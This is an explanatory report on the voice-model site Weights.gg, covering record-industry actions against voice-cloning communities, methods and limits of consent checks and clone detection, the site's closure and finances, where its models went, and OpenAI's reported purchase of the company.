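The first target was AI Hub, the Discord server where hobbyists shared RVC models. The RIAA asked Discord to remove the server on May 26 and again on June 12, then filed a subpoena on June 14 for the identities of certain users. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA asks Discord to remove ‘AI Hub’ server hosting copyrighted songs* reports that the complaint listed only datasets of entire songs, including Mariah Carey's "Always Be My Baby" and 50 Cent's "In Da Club". The RIAA could therefore rely on a much simpler claim about ordinary copies of songs, without addressing whether a model infringes copyright.

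Discord removed some files but left the AI Hub server open, according to CMU's *AI Hub on Discord goes offline* (2023). The server then grew from about 142,000 members in June to more than 500,000 before it disappeared in early October. TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* says repeated copyright complaints were the likely reason, but Discord gave no explanation and the RIAA's part in the removal is unconfirmed. The organisers of a replacement server blamed someone who had edited old posts to add links to copyrighted material. No further legal action against AI Hub's users is known.

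That same month, the RIAA complained to the US Trade Representative about Voicify, a British site that let subscribers paste a YouTube address and choose a celebrity voice. This complaint was about generating audio. According to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Reports AI Vocal Cloning Site 'Voicify' to the U.S. Government*, the RIAA accused Voicify of infringing performers' rights of publicity and objected to it ripping the YouTube track, altering the vocal and giving the user copies of the result. Weights.gg offered much the same process.

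The Trade Representative left voice-cloning sites off the resulting list of "notorious markets", according to CMU's *RIAA welcomes US government's latest piracy reports* (2024). The RIAA dropped the category from its next submission, in October 2024. However, it accused the file-hosting site Krakenfiles of supplying music for training voice models and storing cloned vocals, according to CMU's *"Bulletproof" ISPs in the spotlight as RIAA submits annual piracy gripes* (2024).

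The British record industry's trade body, the BPI, threatened to sue Voicify in late February 2024. The site then changed its name to Jammable and altered some features but continued to offer cloned voices, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI vocal cloning app Voicify offers 3,000 deepfake models*. Hogg (2024) reports in *An AI platform set up by a college student has pulled down* that by March 18 the site had removed its models of Drake and Amy Winehouse. No later lawsuit, settlement or ruling has come to light, so the threat got some models removed without establishing whether British law required it.

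### The record on Weights.gg

No takedown notice, lawsuit or regulatory action against Weights.gg is publicly known. AI Directory links the closure to legal and copyright risk, but it relies on a YouTube video and doesn't identify a specific legal claim.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that rights holders were content to leave the site alone. Takedown notices usually go privately to a site's agent, and a company can settle a dispute before anyone sues. Weights.gg's absence from the RIAA's complaints to the Trade Representative is even weaker evidence, because those complaints cover only foreign markets and the company was in San Francisco.

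404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company* reports that James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to the makers of an AI tool and Discord community for videos of basketball stars. The dispute became public only because the makers revealed it in July 2025. If a singer's lawyers sent Weights.gg a similar letter, neither side has mentioned it publicly.

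## How a site can check consent and remove abusive clones

Very little is known about how Weights.gg moderated its catalogue. According to Spark by MWM, the phone app's store listing links to terms of service and a privacy policy on weights.com, and to Apple's standard licence for apps. No copy of the site's terms has been found, nor has any description of a tool for reporting voices or a count of removals. AI Directory, relying on a YouTube video, says only that user uploads were difficult to moderate at scale.

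AudioCleaner AI and Moge both describe the training process, but neither mentions a step where the person being cloned had to agree. The terms may have required users to promise that they had permission, but even if they did, the catalogue still included Taylor Swift and Donald Trump. MuseHub promoted Replay with "voices inspired by iconic singers and beloved fictional characters".

Sites need to enforce their rules for them to have much effect. AI Hub's organisers had banned members from sharing unlicensed music on their Discord server, according to CMU, but members shared it anyway. A voice library also needs broader rules than an ordinary speech service. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated on October 9, 2026, applies to what users submit and what they create. Weights.gg also needed rules about which models people could publish, because one person could train a model and thousands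 of strangers could choose what songs to make with it.

### Asking for consent before training

A service can start checking consent when a user uploads recordings. The simplest check is a box that the user ticks to confirm they have permission. This gives the site a record of the claim but no evidence that it's true.

A site can make consent harder to fake by asking the person being cloned to read a sentence aloud, preferably a new one each time. Software then checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the training recordings. A fan who has only Taylor Swift's interviews has no recording of her reading that sentence. The check can still fail if someone fakes the statement with another cloning tool, and it doesn't show whether the speaker understood what they were agreeing to.

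Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried the checks at six companies and published the results in March 2025. Brookman (2025) described the test to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio.

| Company | Consent check | Result |
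|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | The researchers easily cloned the voice |
| Resemble AI | A live recording | The researchers easily got round the check |
| Descript | A specific consent statement, read aloud | Somewhat effective |

The last two results come from NBC Miami. Brookman counts only the first four products as easy to misuse, presumably because Resemble AI at least made misuse harder. Descript had the best consent check, but it was one of four companies that asked only for a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports recommends also collecting credit card details, so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer.

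Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study had a small sample and relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies didn't reply. The target was also an ordinary employee, so the test couldn't show how well the products protect celebrities. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update, but that block would not have protected the employee.

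A newer test did include a public figure. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, accuses Speechify of unfair and deceptive practices. By July 2026 Speechify was asking users to read a script, but the testers found that it didn't check whether they had read the right words. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message from the fake New Hampshire calls of 2024. They also tried scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild asks for bail money, and Speechify generated all of them. The complaint presents one side's case, but it describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

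*Alania-2* (2026), a paper by the developers of a Turkish text-to-speech system, describes a stricter arrangement. Every user must state that they have the speaker's consent, and the service stores the statement with the voice. For a clone that involves training, the speaker must also read a text live, and software compares the reading with the training recordings. The developers admit that clones made from short clips skip the live reading, so the user's statement is the only evidence of consent. They delete uploaded recordings seven days after training, which protects the speaker's privacy but prevents anyone from examining the recordings if a complaint arrives a month later.

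All these checks assume that the service trains the model. When a hobbyist uploads a finished RVC model, the site receives no playable recordings. It could still ask for a spoken consent statement, use the model to convert a standard test clip, and compare the two voices. Without a step like this, a strict rule for training on the site would encourage people to train elsewhere. Many of the site's early voices probably came from other communities, so checks that covered only training on the site would have missed them.

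### Matching a model against known voices

A service can also look for people who are likely to object. It collects reference recordings of well-known singers and politicians, and a neural network reduces each voice to a list of numbers called an embedding. The network has learned to give similar lists to recordings of the same person. The service then makes an embedding of the new voice and measures how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

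similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is between −1 and 1, and the service flags every pair above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more clones but also flags more people who merely sound alike. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used embeddings of 192 numbers to find the most similar other speaker for each of 220 people. The average similarity between these pairs of different people was 0.6. In a larger collection, each voice is likely to have an even closer match.

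With RVC models, some of the performer's timbre remains in the converted audio, so a Swift model may score lower when tested with a man's singing than with a woman's. A careful service would test each model with several clips.

Matching also protects only the people in the reference collection. It could catch a clone of Trump but not one of a user's former partner. Adding everyone would require a huge database of voiceprints, which creates a privacy problem. The developers of *Alania-2* ask for separate consent to the biometric comparison and don't store the embeddings. Data that identifies a person from their voice plausibly counts as an individual identification code under Japanese privacy law, according to *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026).

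### A worked example

Suppose Weights.gg had run a matcher on its whole catalogue, which AI Search reported as 35,000 models. Assume that 14,000 of them imitate real people, and that the matcher finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a real person | 13,300 | 700 | 14,000 |
| Harmless | 420 | 20,580 | 21,000 |
| Total | 13,720 | 21,280 | 35,000 |

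About 3% of the flags are wrong. If the site automatically deleted every flagged model, 420 makers would lose harmless work, such as a voice for an invented character that happens to sound like an actor, and 700 unflagged imitations would stay online.

The same error rates are a much bigger problem when the site is looking for one person. Suppose a singer asks it to find her clones, and there are 20 among its 35,000 models. The matcher finds 19, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 34,980, or about 700, so only one flag in 38 is correct. The site could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but it would miss more of her clones.

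The matcher also can't show whether anyone gave consent, because an unauthorised model of a person's voice can sound identical to one that the person authorised or made. If 2,000 of the 14,000 people had agreed, the matcher would flag about 1,900 of their models. Adding the 420 harmless ones gives about 2,320 flagged models that the site should keep, or 17% of all flags. Somebody has to check the maker's account, the consent record and any licence.

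Reviewing 13,720 flags at five minutes per model would take about 1,140 hours. That is nearly five full working weeks for each of the six people who reportedly worked at Weights.gg, before they look at any new uploads.

### What reviewers can hear

Reviewers can help check whose voice a model clones. In one of the two experiments by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers had made the clones with ElevenLabs from each speaker's first two recordings. The median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time when a pair combined a real voice with its clone, and 11% of the time when it combined two real people with similar voices. A reviewer could therefore dismiss many of the matcher's false alarms by listening, but would also reject some genuine matches.

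People are much worse at telling whether a voice is artificial. In the second experiment, 300 other listeners correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. Longer clips made the task easier.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to tell them apart. They ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each. One used 40 real voices and 40 clones, each made with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech. Listeners called 62% of the real voices human, and 58% of the clones. The researchers summarise such results with a measure called d′:

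d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices that listeners called human, F is the share of clones they called human, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell real voices from clones. The overall shares give a d′ of 0.306 − 0.202, or about 0.10, which matches the average across individual listeners and was not significantly above zero.

In another experiment, the listeners heard real voices and artificial voices that weren't copies of anyone. They judged 81% of the real voices to be human, but only 41% of the artificial ones. The third experiment mixed real, cloned and invented voices, and listeners judged 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones to be human. The clones were therefore much more convincing than the invented voices.

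These results may exaggerate how well clones deceive people in daily life. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every recording, used single sentences, and chose speakers the listeners didn't know. Neither study tested RVC or singing. Still, a moderator who receives a supposedly leaked recording shouldn't decide whether it's real just by listening.

*VIPBench* (2026) collects listeners' judgements of real and cloned voices from 100 public figures, partly so that developers can train software to predict which clones people will accept as the real person's voice. Such software could suit moderation better than an ordinary similarity score, because a clone does more damage when people recognise the voice. But all the speakers have American English accents and almost all the clones come from one commercial system, so the dataset can't show how well the software would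 work for a Korean singer or a private individual.

### Names and search

A name filter costs far less than voice matching. The site keeps a list of protected names and checks titles, tags and descriptions against it when a user publishes a model. It can also block searches for those names. The filter catches a model called "Taylor Swift" but misses one with a nickname or a misspelling, and it may block an ordinary person who shares a famous name.

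404 Media reported on two singing models of the Chinese president Xi Jinping that Hugging Face had removed. One had Xi's name in its title, but the other was called "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4", after a cartoon bear that people use to mock him. A filter for "Xi Jinping" would have found only the first. Hugging Face had left models of Biden online. A site that protects some politicians from imitation and not others needs to explain why, or users will reasonably suspect political pressure.

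If Weights.gg had left models of real people out of its search results and rankings until someone confirmed those people's consent, the models would have reached fewer people, even while they stayed online.

### Checks on the finished audio

When a user types text for a clone to speak, the service can scan the words before producing any sound. Consumer Reports recommends blocking sexual content and phrases that are common in scams. Such a filter would stop a crude request for gift cards, but a sentence such as "I've had an accident, please call me" can be harmless or fraudulent depending on the context. Song covers are harder to scan because the service must first transcribe the user's audio, and speech recognition makes many mistakes with singing.

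A watermark helps after the audio leaves the site. The generator adds a faint pattern that people shouldn't notice but a matching detector can find. If a suspicious clip appears on YouTube, the detector can show that it came from a particular service, which may then be able to trace the account. ElevenLabs also attaches signed metadata, a tamper-evident label stored in the file, according to Biometric Update. Re-recording the sound from a loudspeaker removes the label. A watermark may survive this, though noise, compression and deliberate editing can weaken it.

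Neither method shows whether the person agreed to the clone, and a clip without a mark isn't necessarily real. Marking also depends on who controls the generator. Weights.gg could have marked everything its servers produced and built a watermark into Replay. But anyone could also download its models and run them in the original RVC program, which the company didn't control.

Some developers still leave watermarks out. *Alania-2* labels its responses as AI-generated but does not yet watermark the audio.

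### Removing a voice after publication

A complaint from the person whose voice was cloned is direct evidence that they object, which no automatic check can provide. The site still has to confirm who is complaining, since a rival could impersonate a singer to get a popular model removed. A short live reading would help here too.

Complaints only help people who know their voice has been cloned. Swift has staff who can search for her name, but a teacher whose pupils made a model may never hear of it. A site can reduce the burden on the people cloned by letting any visitor report a voice and hiding the model while a reviewer checks for consent.

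After deleting a model, the site can store its hash, a short code calculated from the file, and block any upload with the same hash. But changing any part of the file changes the hash, and retraining on the same recordings produces a different file, so the site also needs to compare the voices. It should also treat models of the same person as a group. When Jammable removed Drake and Amy Winehouse, they were only two of the voices in a catalogue that Fortune put at 3,000.

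The site can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Those models made pictures, but RVC voice models are just as easy to copy.

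### Evidence of harm

Criminals and political operatives have used cloned voices. Brookman told the Senate that in 2019 the head of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary after a call that seemed to come from his boss. Someone reportedly lost $690,000 after a fake Elon Musk endorsed an investment. Scammers used an imitation of Taylor Swift to advertise cookware. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a leading candidate boasting about rigging the election spread widely.

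Brookman also quotes Consumer Reports members who received calls from supposed grandchildren in trouble. Several were sure they had recognised the voice. These accounts are less conclusive because nobody tested the calls, and people fell for such scams before voice cloning existed. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites Federal Trade Commission data showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, but that figure includes scams that didn't use AI.

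The fake Biden calls have the clearest origin. A magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose cloning plans started at $5 a month, according to Barrington and colleagues. The magician needed a script and a service that could clone a voice from a short clip, but not a library of models.

No documented fraud or political deception has been traced to Weights.gg, and none of the cases above has a known link to an RVC model shared on any other site. *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* points out that RVC is fast enough to change a caller's voice during a conversation. That makes fraud with a shared model plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has committed it.

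The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), which classifies risks using reports of real incidents, found that most of the reports didn't identify the technology. The platforms it does name include Jammable (the closest equivalent to Weights.gg), ElevenLabs, Uberduck and Replica Studios. It links the group to unauthorised uses including pornography, celebrity impersonation and defamation.

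Incident counts also mix very different harms, so an unauthorised song and a stolen pension can each count as one incident. For example, OECD's *UK Music Industry Threatens Legal Action Against AI Voice Cloning Platform Jammable*, a partly AI-written entry in a public database, classifies that copyright dispute as an AI incident.

The documented problem with Weights.gg is that it spread clones of people who hadn't agreed to them. Some people would count that as harm even if every user only made songs. V.O.I.C.E warns that fan clones of celebrities could gradually make people care less about ordinary individuals' consent too. This worry is reasonable but hard to measure, and one site's contribution would be even harder to isolate.

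### If the tools are available anyway

Hoodline (2026) presents the critics' view that a public, searchable catalogue of celebrity and political clones feeds fears about deepfakes and elections. Defenders of open catalogues can reply that RVC is free, its code is public and copies of the models are on several sites. If Weights.gg had banned clones of real people, a determined user could have gone elsewhere or trained a model at home, so strict checks would mostly have inconvenienced fans and satirists.

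The reply is right about determined users but less convincing about everyone else, because more people do something when it is easier. Brookman says that in the vast majority of the cases he describes, the perpetrators used commercially available tools instead of building their own. Weights.gg let people use a celebrity's voice with a few taps on a phone, and a site like that can also make the process require more effort.

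Checks on Weights.gg could have reduced casual celebrity impersonation but would have done little about family scams. A catalogue of famous voices is useful for faking an endorsement or a political speech, but a scammer imitating somebody's grandson needs a voice that isn't in it. A service that clones a voice from a short clip is a much better tool for that.

The most proportionate approach would have been to match the consent check to how a model could be used. The site could have let users train and keep private models after a spoken consent statement, and confirmed that the speaker matched the recordings before letting users publish a model. Models of celebrities would have needed permission from the celebrity or their representative. Requiring that permission would have removed much of the site's appeal, since many people came to hear famous singers perform songs they had never recorded.

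## Why Weights.gg closed and what happened to its models

Checking consent for tens of thousands of voices would have cost money, and Weights.gg apparently had little to spare. The company said it had never been profitable, according to AudioCleaner AI, a rival service that published the only detailed account of the closure announcement. No copy of the announcement has turned up, so its wording and exact date are unknown.

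### The last weeks

The announcement came in March 2026, according to DT Next, and no later than March 24. On that day a user started a petition, *Demand Weights.com create a backup app and website!*, which mentions the shutdown planned for March 31. Users therefore had between one week and one month to prepare.

Some of them may have wasted that time thinking the closure was a prank. According to the petition, the site had played pranks around April Fools' Day before, and the petition's author wasn't sure whether this was another one. The petition got 21 signatures toward its goal of 1,000.

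The petition also describes Weights.com as a fitness service that tracks workouts. A second petition, *Save weights.gg from shutting down*, makes the same mistake and suggests a partnership with fitness brands. Both petitioners probably used software to write the text, and the mistake came from the site's name. The petitions are therefore poor evidence of what the company told its users, but somebody who knew the site must have supplied the details about the closing date and the pranks.

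AudioCleaner AI said the services would go offline after March 31, while The Decoder dates the company's farewell notice to April 1. The simplest explanation is that March 31 was the last day of service and the notice replaced the site the next day.

### What users lost

According to AudioCleaner AI, users would lose access to all their content after the shutdown, including the voices they had trained. In *My New Go-To for AI Cover*, Hayes (2026) describes losing half-finished remixes and "a few trained voice models". The post recommends AudioCleaner AI and links to its list of alternatives, so it may be advertising rather than an independent account.

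Neither page mentions a way to export everything before the deadline. The site had let users download individual models in 2023, but it isn't known whether downloads still worked in March 2026, or whether the company reminded people to make them. If downloads did work, saving models was easy, since ten take up about 750 megabytes without their index files.

Anyone who had kept the original recordings could train a similar voice again with RVC. This was harder for people who had pasted a YouTube address into the site, because they might never have had the audio on their own computers. The AI characters probably could not be saved in a usable form, since their memories of past chats were part of the company's service.

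It is also unclear whether subscribers got their money back. Apple handles refund requests for iPhone app purchases, but people who subscribed on the website would have had to ask Weights.gg or their bank. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reports that Replica Studios, a synthetic voice company that closed in 2025, told users to download their data and offered refunds for recent purchases. Weights.gg may have done the same, but no refund terms have been found.

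### Three explanations for the closure

The best-supported explanation is that Weights.gg ran out of money or expected to. According to AudioCleaner AI's summary of the announcement, the team tried several ways of making money, but none covered the operating costs. Dealing with abuse and spam and keeping the site safe also took more resources than the team had.

AudioCleaner AI wanted to win over the site's users, so it isn't a neutral source. But it had no obvious reason to invent this explanation, and readers could check it against the announcement while the site was still up. Hayes also mentions "profitability issues", possibly repeating AudioCleaner AI. The second petition suggests new funding or subscriptions, which fits a company short of money. (Weights.gg already had subscriptions.)

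Replica Studios shows that a voice company can fail for financial reasons even when it has permission to use its voices. In 2023 it signed an agreement with the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA to license voices and pay the actors. MultiLingual reports that the company struggled to raise money and blamed a competitive market and its failure to become profitable.

AI Directory instead links the closure to legal and copyright risk and to the difficulty of moderating uploads, but its evidence is weak. It cites a YouTube video called "End Of An Era: Goodbye, Weights.gg" without saying who made it or how they knew. It also lists The New York Times as its source, but DT Next's long version of the Times report gives no reason for the closure.

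The financial and legal explanations overlap. Both include moderation, and legal risk can cost a company money even if nobody sues, for example by deterring investors or making it pay lawyers to assess complaints. A company also has good reason not to mention a legal threat in a farewell to its users. But no known complaint or lawsuit supports the legal explanation, while the financial one apparently comes from the company itself.

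The weakest explanation is that OpenAI shut the site down. Hoodline's *SF’s OpenAI Snaps Up Voice‑Clone Upstart, Erases Star‑Studded Library Overnight* (2026), an AI-assisted article, says OpenAI bought the company and then took the service offline. It gives no evidence for that order of events, and the date of the sale isn't public.

### How long $4 million might have lasted

The company's accounts are private, but a rough calculation shows how a small and mostly free service could have spent everything it raised. The team of six, the $4 million and the 2.2 million monthly visits come from published reports. The other figures are assumptions:

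- each employee cost $200,000 a year
- 5% of visits started a job on the company's servers, at 25 cents per job
- two moderators cost $60,000 each a year
- the company had no income

| Cost | Calculation | Per year | How long $4 million lasts with this and the costs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 × $200,000 | $1,200,000 | 3.3 years |
| Computing | 2.2 million × 5% × $0.25 × 12 months | $330,000 | 2.6 years |
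| Moderators | 2 × $60,000 | $120,000 | 2.4 years |

The site was online for at least 2.4 years, from October 2023 to March 2026. The match with how long its funding would have lasted is a coincidence, since the company had some income, may have started with a smaller team and didn't necessarily raise all its money at the beginning. But it shows that the financial explanation is plausible even without any unusual expense.

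Computing is the least certain cost. The assumptions give 110,000 jobs a month at 25 cents each, or $27,500. At 2 cents a job, the bill would be only $2,200. If 20% of visits started a job at 25 cents, it would be $110,000, more than the whole team's pay. The bill also depended heavily on how many people trained voices for free.

With all three costs, the company would have needed $137,500 a month to break even. Its subscription price isn't known, but at $10 a month it would have needed 13,750 subscribers. If the average visitor came five times a month, the 2.2 million visits came from 440,000 people, and about 3% of them would have had to subscribe.

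The figure of 2.2 million visits comes from the site's busiest month. With half as many visits, the computing bill would halve, but staff and moderator pay would stay the same. The company would then need 12,375 subscribers from 220,000 visitors, or nearly 6%. It also competed with free software, including its own Replay. People who converted songs in Replay cost the company little in computing but had less reason to subscribe.

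### What closing a site can remove

Weights.gg could switch off its own servers, but it couldn't delete files from other people's computers.

| Part of the service | After the closure |
|---|---|
| Search, rankings, likes and comments | Gone |
| Training and conversion on the company's servers | Gone |
| Models stored only on the site | No longer available to the public |
| Models that users had downloaded | Still usable in RVC and compatible programs |
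| Covers posted on YouTube, TikTok and elsewhere | Unaffected |
| Copies of Replay already installed | Probably still usable at least in part, but untested |

A downloaded model still works in RVC because neither the model nor RVC depends on Weights.gg. Applio, another free voice conversion program, also works without the site, and its code has the same permissive licence as RVC.

The closure removed information that wasn't in the model files. A .pth file with a name like "taylor2" doesn't show who made it, which recordings they used or whether other people thought it sounded good. Without the site's pictures and comments, someone who finds several models of the same singer has to test each one.

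The closure also removed some backups. The maker Voxelcraft had directed people to Weights.gg for voices accidentally deleted from Hugging Face. Those voices became publicly unavailable again unless someone had downloaded them or posted them elsewhere.

### Whether Replay still works

IT Voice's *OpenAI Quietly Acquires Voice Cloning Startup Weights.gg to Boost Audio AI Capabilities* says Replay ceased operations on April 1 along with the website. That can't be true of every copy, because Replay ran on users' own computers. The company could stop offering and updating the program, but an installed copy already had the software for separating and converting vocals, plus any voices the user had downloaded.

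Such an installation probably still works without the company's servers, unless Replay has to contact one when it starts. Even then, users would lose the features that depended on the internet, such as sharing a cover by link or downloading another voice from the company's library.

A new installation is less likely to work. In a MuseHub review, one user described downloading Replay, waiting while it fetched additional AI components, and then finding that it got stuck. The review is undated, so the problem may have had nothing to do with the closure, but it shows that the installer didn't include everything the program needed. If the additional components were on a server that Weights.gg has switched off, somebody who saved the installer can't finish setting up the program.

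Another reviewer noticed that MuseHub's version was older than the one on the company's website, so MuseHub is an imperfect backup even if it continues to offer the program. Nobody seems to have published a test of an old or new installation since April 1.

### Whether anyone saved the catalogue

No public archive of the Weights.gg catalogue has been found. *Deathwatch*, a list of closing websites kept by Archive Team, a volunteer group that tries to preserve them, has no entry for Weights.gg under March or April 2026. The list is broad enough to include a custom keyboard shop and Niji Voice, an AI voice service that closed that February. The volunteers may not have heard about Weights.gg in time.

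One person could have copied most of the catalogue if the site had allowed it, since the roughly 2.6 terabytes of models would have taken about two and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second. Someone may have done this privately, although the site required an account and may have limited downloads.

According to 404 Media, users of the image-model site Civitai began archiving its models on Discord in early May 2025, when Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. The effort grew after Civitai announced its ban on models of real people and gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Someone also set up a site to keep removed models available. AlternativeTo's *CivitAIArchive* describes the site as free and usable without registration.

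Weights.gg users could technically have done the same, since voice models are also files that anyone can copy. But Civitai's users had a clear early warning and a specific group of models to save, while at least one Weights.gg user suspected a prank a week before the deadline. Weights.gg users may also have felt less need to save models because many of the older voices were already available elsewhere.

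The models most likely to have survived are the ones that hobbyists trained at home in 2023 and posted in several places. AI Hub's Discord server relied on files stored on Hugging Face, so the files remained when the server disappeared. The biggest losses were probably voices that users trained on Weights.gg, because those files stayed on the site's servers and many makers may never have downloaded a copy. A popular Taylor Swift model had a much better chance of surviving, since thousands of people may have had a reason to save it.

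### Where people find voice models now

Hugging Face still hosts many of the models. For example, an account called cherryjoongie shares voice models of the K-pop group ATEEZ there, with instructions for copying a file's address into an online version of RVC.

Other people have rebuilt some of the convenience of Weights.gg. *Ultimate RVC*, a program hosted on Hugging Face, has a table of public voice models that users can search or filter by tags such as "Anime" and "Real person". Selecting a row fills in the model's name and download address. One entry, for a character from the Hyperdimension Neptunia games, dates from July 2023 and links to a zip file on Hugging Face.

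A thread on GitHub, a site where developers share code, directs users of an RVC installer to a 450-gigabyte collection of voice models. At 75 megabytes each, that would be about 6,000 models, or a sixth of the number once reported for Weights.gg. It is unclear from the thread whether any of them came from there. The installer also downloads more than 30 demonstration voices, so a new user can start without searching for any.

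Other models exist only in private. One maker had the only copies of some older voices and, in a notice on Hugging Face, refused to share them for fear of a copyright complaint or a visit from the authorities. A search of public sites therefore can't show how many voice models still exist.

People who don't want to handle files can use another hosted service. AudioCleaner AI recommends ten alternatives, four of which make AI covers: Jammable, Vocalize.fm, Covers.ai and AudioCleaner AI itself. AudioCleaner AI advertises many of the same kinds of voices as Weights.gg, including Taylor Swift, Blackpink and SpongeBob. Competitors began advertising for Weights.gg's users immediately after it closed.

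The future of the public files depends heavily on Hugging Face, which holds about 3 million open models of all kinds. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers could still choose their own models and wouldn't have to use Nvidia's chips.

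Despite that promise, it is unclear what will happen to voice models of real people. Hugging Face had already removed some, including the two of Xi Jinping, and a much larger owner could be more cautious about complaints. If that owner deleted the voice collections, many links in a table like *Ultimate RVC*'s would stop working at once, though the program would still run.

Some users want to avoid depending on one company. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one describes building a registry that uses torrents, which let people download files directly from one another's computers. No single host can then delete a model, but it remains available only while somebody keeps sharing it. Another user points out that some trained models are too large to host elsewhere at a reasonable cost. Voice models are much smaller than most, so hobbyists could move them more easily.

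## What OpenAI bought and what it has done with it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acquired the company's intellectual property and took on its staff. OpenAI has not announced the purchase, and almost everything known about it comes from the two anonymous sources in the New York Times report of May 15, 2026. According to DT Next, they said the half-dozen employees had already joined different teams across OpenAI. They also thought OpenAI was unlikely to release anything similar to Weights.gg. The price is unknown, so it is unclear whether the investors got their $4 million back.

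One founder has confirmed part of this account. A newer version of DeCaro's introductory page lists a current job at OpenAI and describes DeCaro as formerly "a founder of Weights". The page doesn't mention a sale or give a start date for the job, so it supports the claim about hiring but not the claim about intellectual property. No securities filing mentioning the deal has come to light, nor has any statement about it from OpenAI.

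Hoodline, citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI planned to add both the team and the technology to its existing work on voice models. This differs slightly from the Times' description of a team that had split up, though both accounts could be true if some of the six joined voice teams and others didn't. The Times' account is safer because Hoodline's article is AI-assisted and second-hand.

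### Before or after the closure announcement

The Times' sources dated the purchase only to "this year", meaning between January 1 and May 15. Weights.gg announced its closure in March, about midway through that period. IT Voice and Hoodline both put the purchase before the closure, but neither dates the agreement. Biometric Update correctly says that news of the purchase came after the announcement, but that doesn't show when the companies made the deal.

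If OpenAI agreed to buy the company before the announcement, the closure may have been a condition of the sale, or a result of the whole team leaving for new jobs. The company's explanation that it had never made a profit could still be true, since a company short of money has good reason to sell. But it would have left out the sale, and users who knew about a buyer might have wanted to delete their recordings.

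If the agreement came later, Weights.gg decided to close without OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI hired people who would soon have needed new jobs. OpenAI could probably also have paid less, because the site no longer had any users.

The two events may also have overlapped. Founders who are running out of money often look for a buyer while they prepare to close, so talks could have started in February and ended with a contract in April. DeCaro's start date at OpenAI would narrow the possibilities, but even a dated contract wouldn't show when the talks began.

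### What the intellectual property could include

None of the reports lists what OpenAI received. Weights.gg could sell only the rights it had, and much of what its users valued belonged to other people.

| Item | Could Weights.gg have sold it? |
|---|---|
| The company's own code for the website, phone app and Replay | Yes |
| The name and web addresses | Yes |
| RVC | No need, because its licence already lets anyone use it |
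| Voice models that users trained | Copies, perhaps, along with any rights the users had granted in the site's terms |
| Recordings, accounts, comments and chats | Perhaps, depending on the privacy policy and the law |
| Rights in Taylor Swift's voice or albums | No |

It is unclear whether Weights.gg deleted the users' models and recordings, kept them or passed them to OpenAI. AudioCleaner AI reported that users would lose access to them, which could happen in any of these cases.

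The models themselves would have been of little use to OpenAI, because each works only in RVC or a compatible program and OpenAI could already copy a voice from a short clip. The recordings might have been more useful for training, and the likes and comments showed which clones people enjoyed. But training on unauthorised celebrity recordings would have risked a lawsuit. When the deal became public, nine other technology companies were facing lawsuits in Illinois over voiceprints.

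### Why OpenAI might have wanted the company

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI bought Weights.gg mainly to hire its team. It hired all of them, gave them different jobs and didn't continue the product. An earlier version of DeCaro's page describes a full-stack engineer (someone who builds both the part of a service that users see and the systems behind it) with experience in growth, security and product work. Those skills are useful in many parts of a company with a popular app and aren't specific to voice cloning.

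OpenAI has bought other small companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*, reports that it acquired a presentation startup about a year old, and calls the deal an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly to get the staff. That deal was obviously connected to a product OpenAI was building, while the Weights.gg staff went to several different teams.

The purchase of intellectual property is consistent with this explanation, because buyers often want it even when they mainly want the people. If OpenAI had hired the six engineers without buying their old code, someone else could have acquired the code and accused the engineers of reusing it.

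There is less evidence that OpenAI bought Weights.gg mainly for its technology. OpenAI had its own voice-cloning model before RVC's code became public. Weights.gg had experience that OpenAI may have lacked, such as converting singing and making voice software run on ordinary home computers. But OpenAI didn't mention Weights.gg or either ability in its July and September 2026 announcements of its new voice model. Weights.gg's staff may still have contributed to the model, since companies rarely explain which employees worked on which feature.

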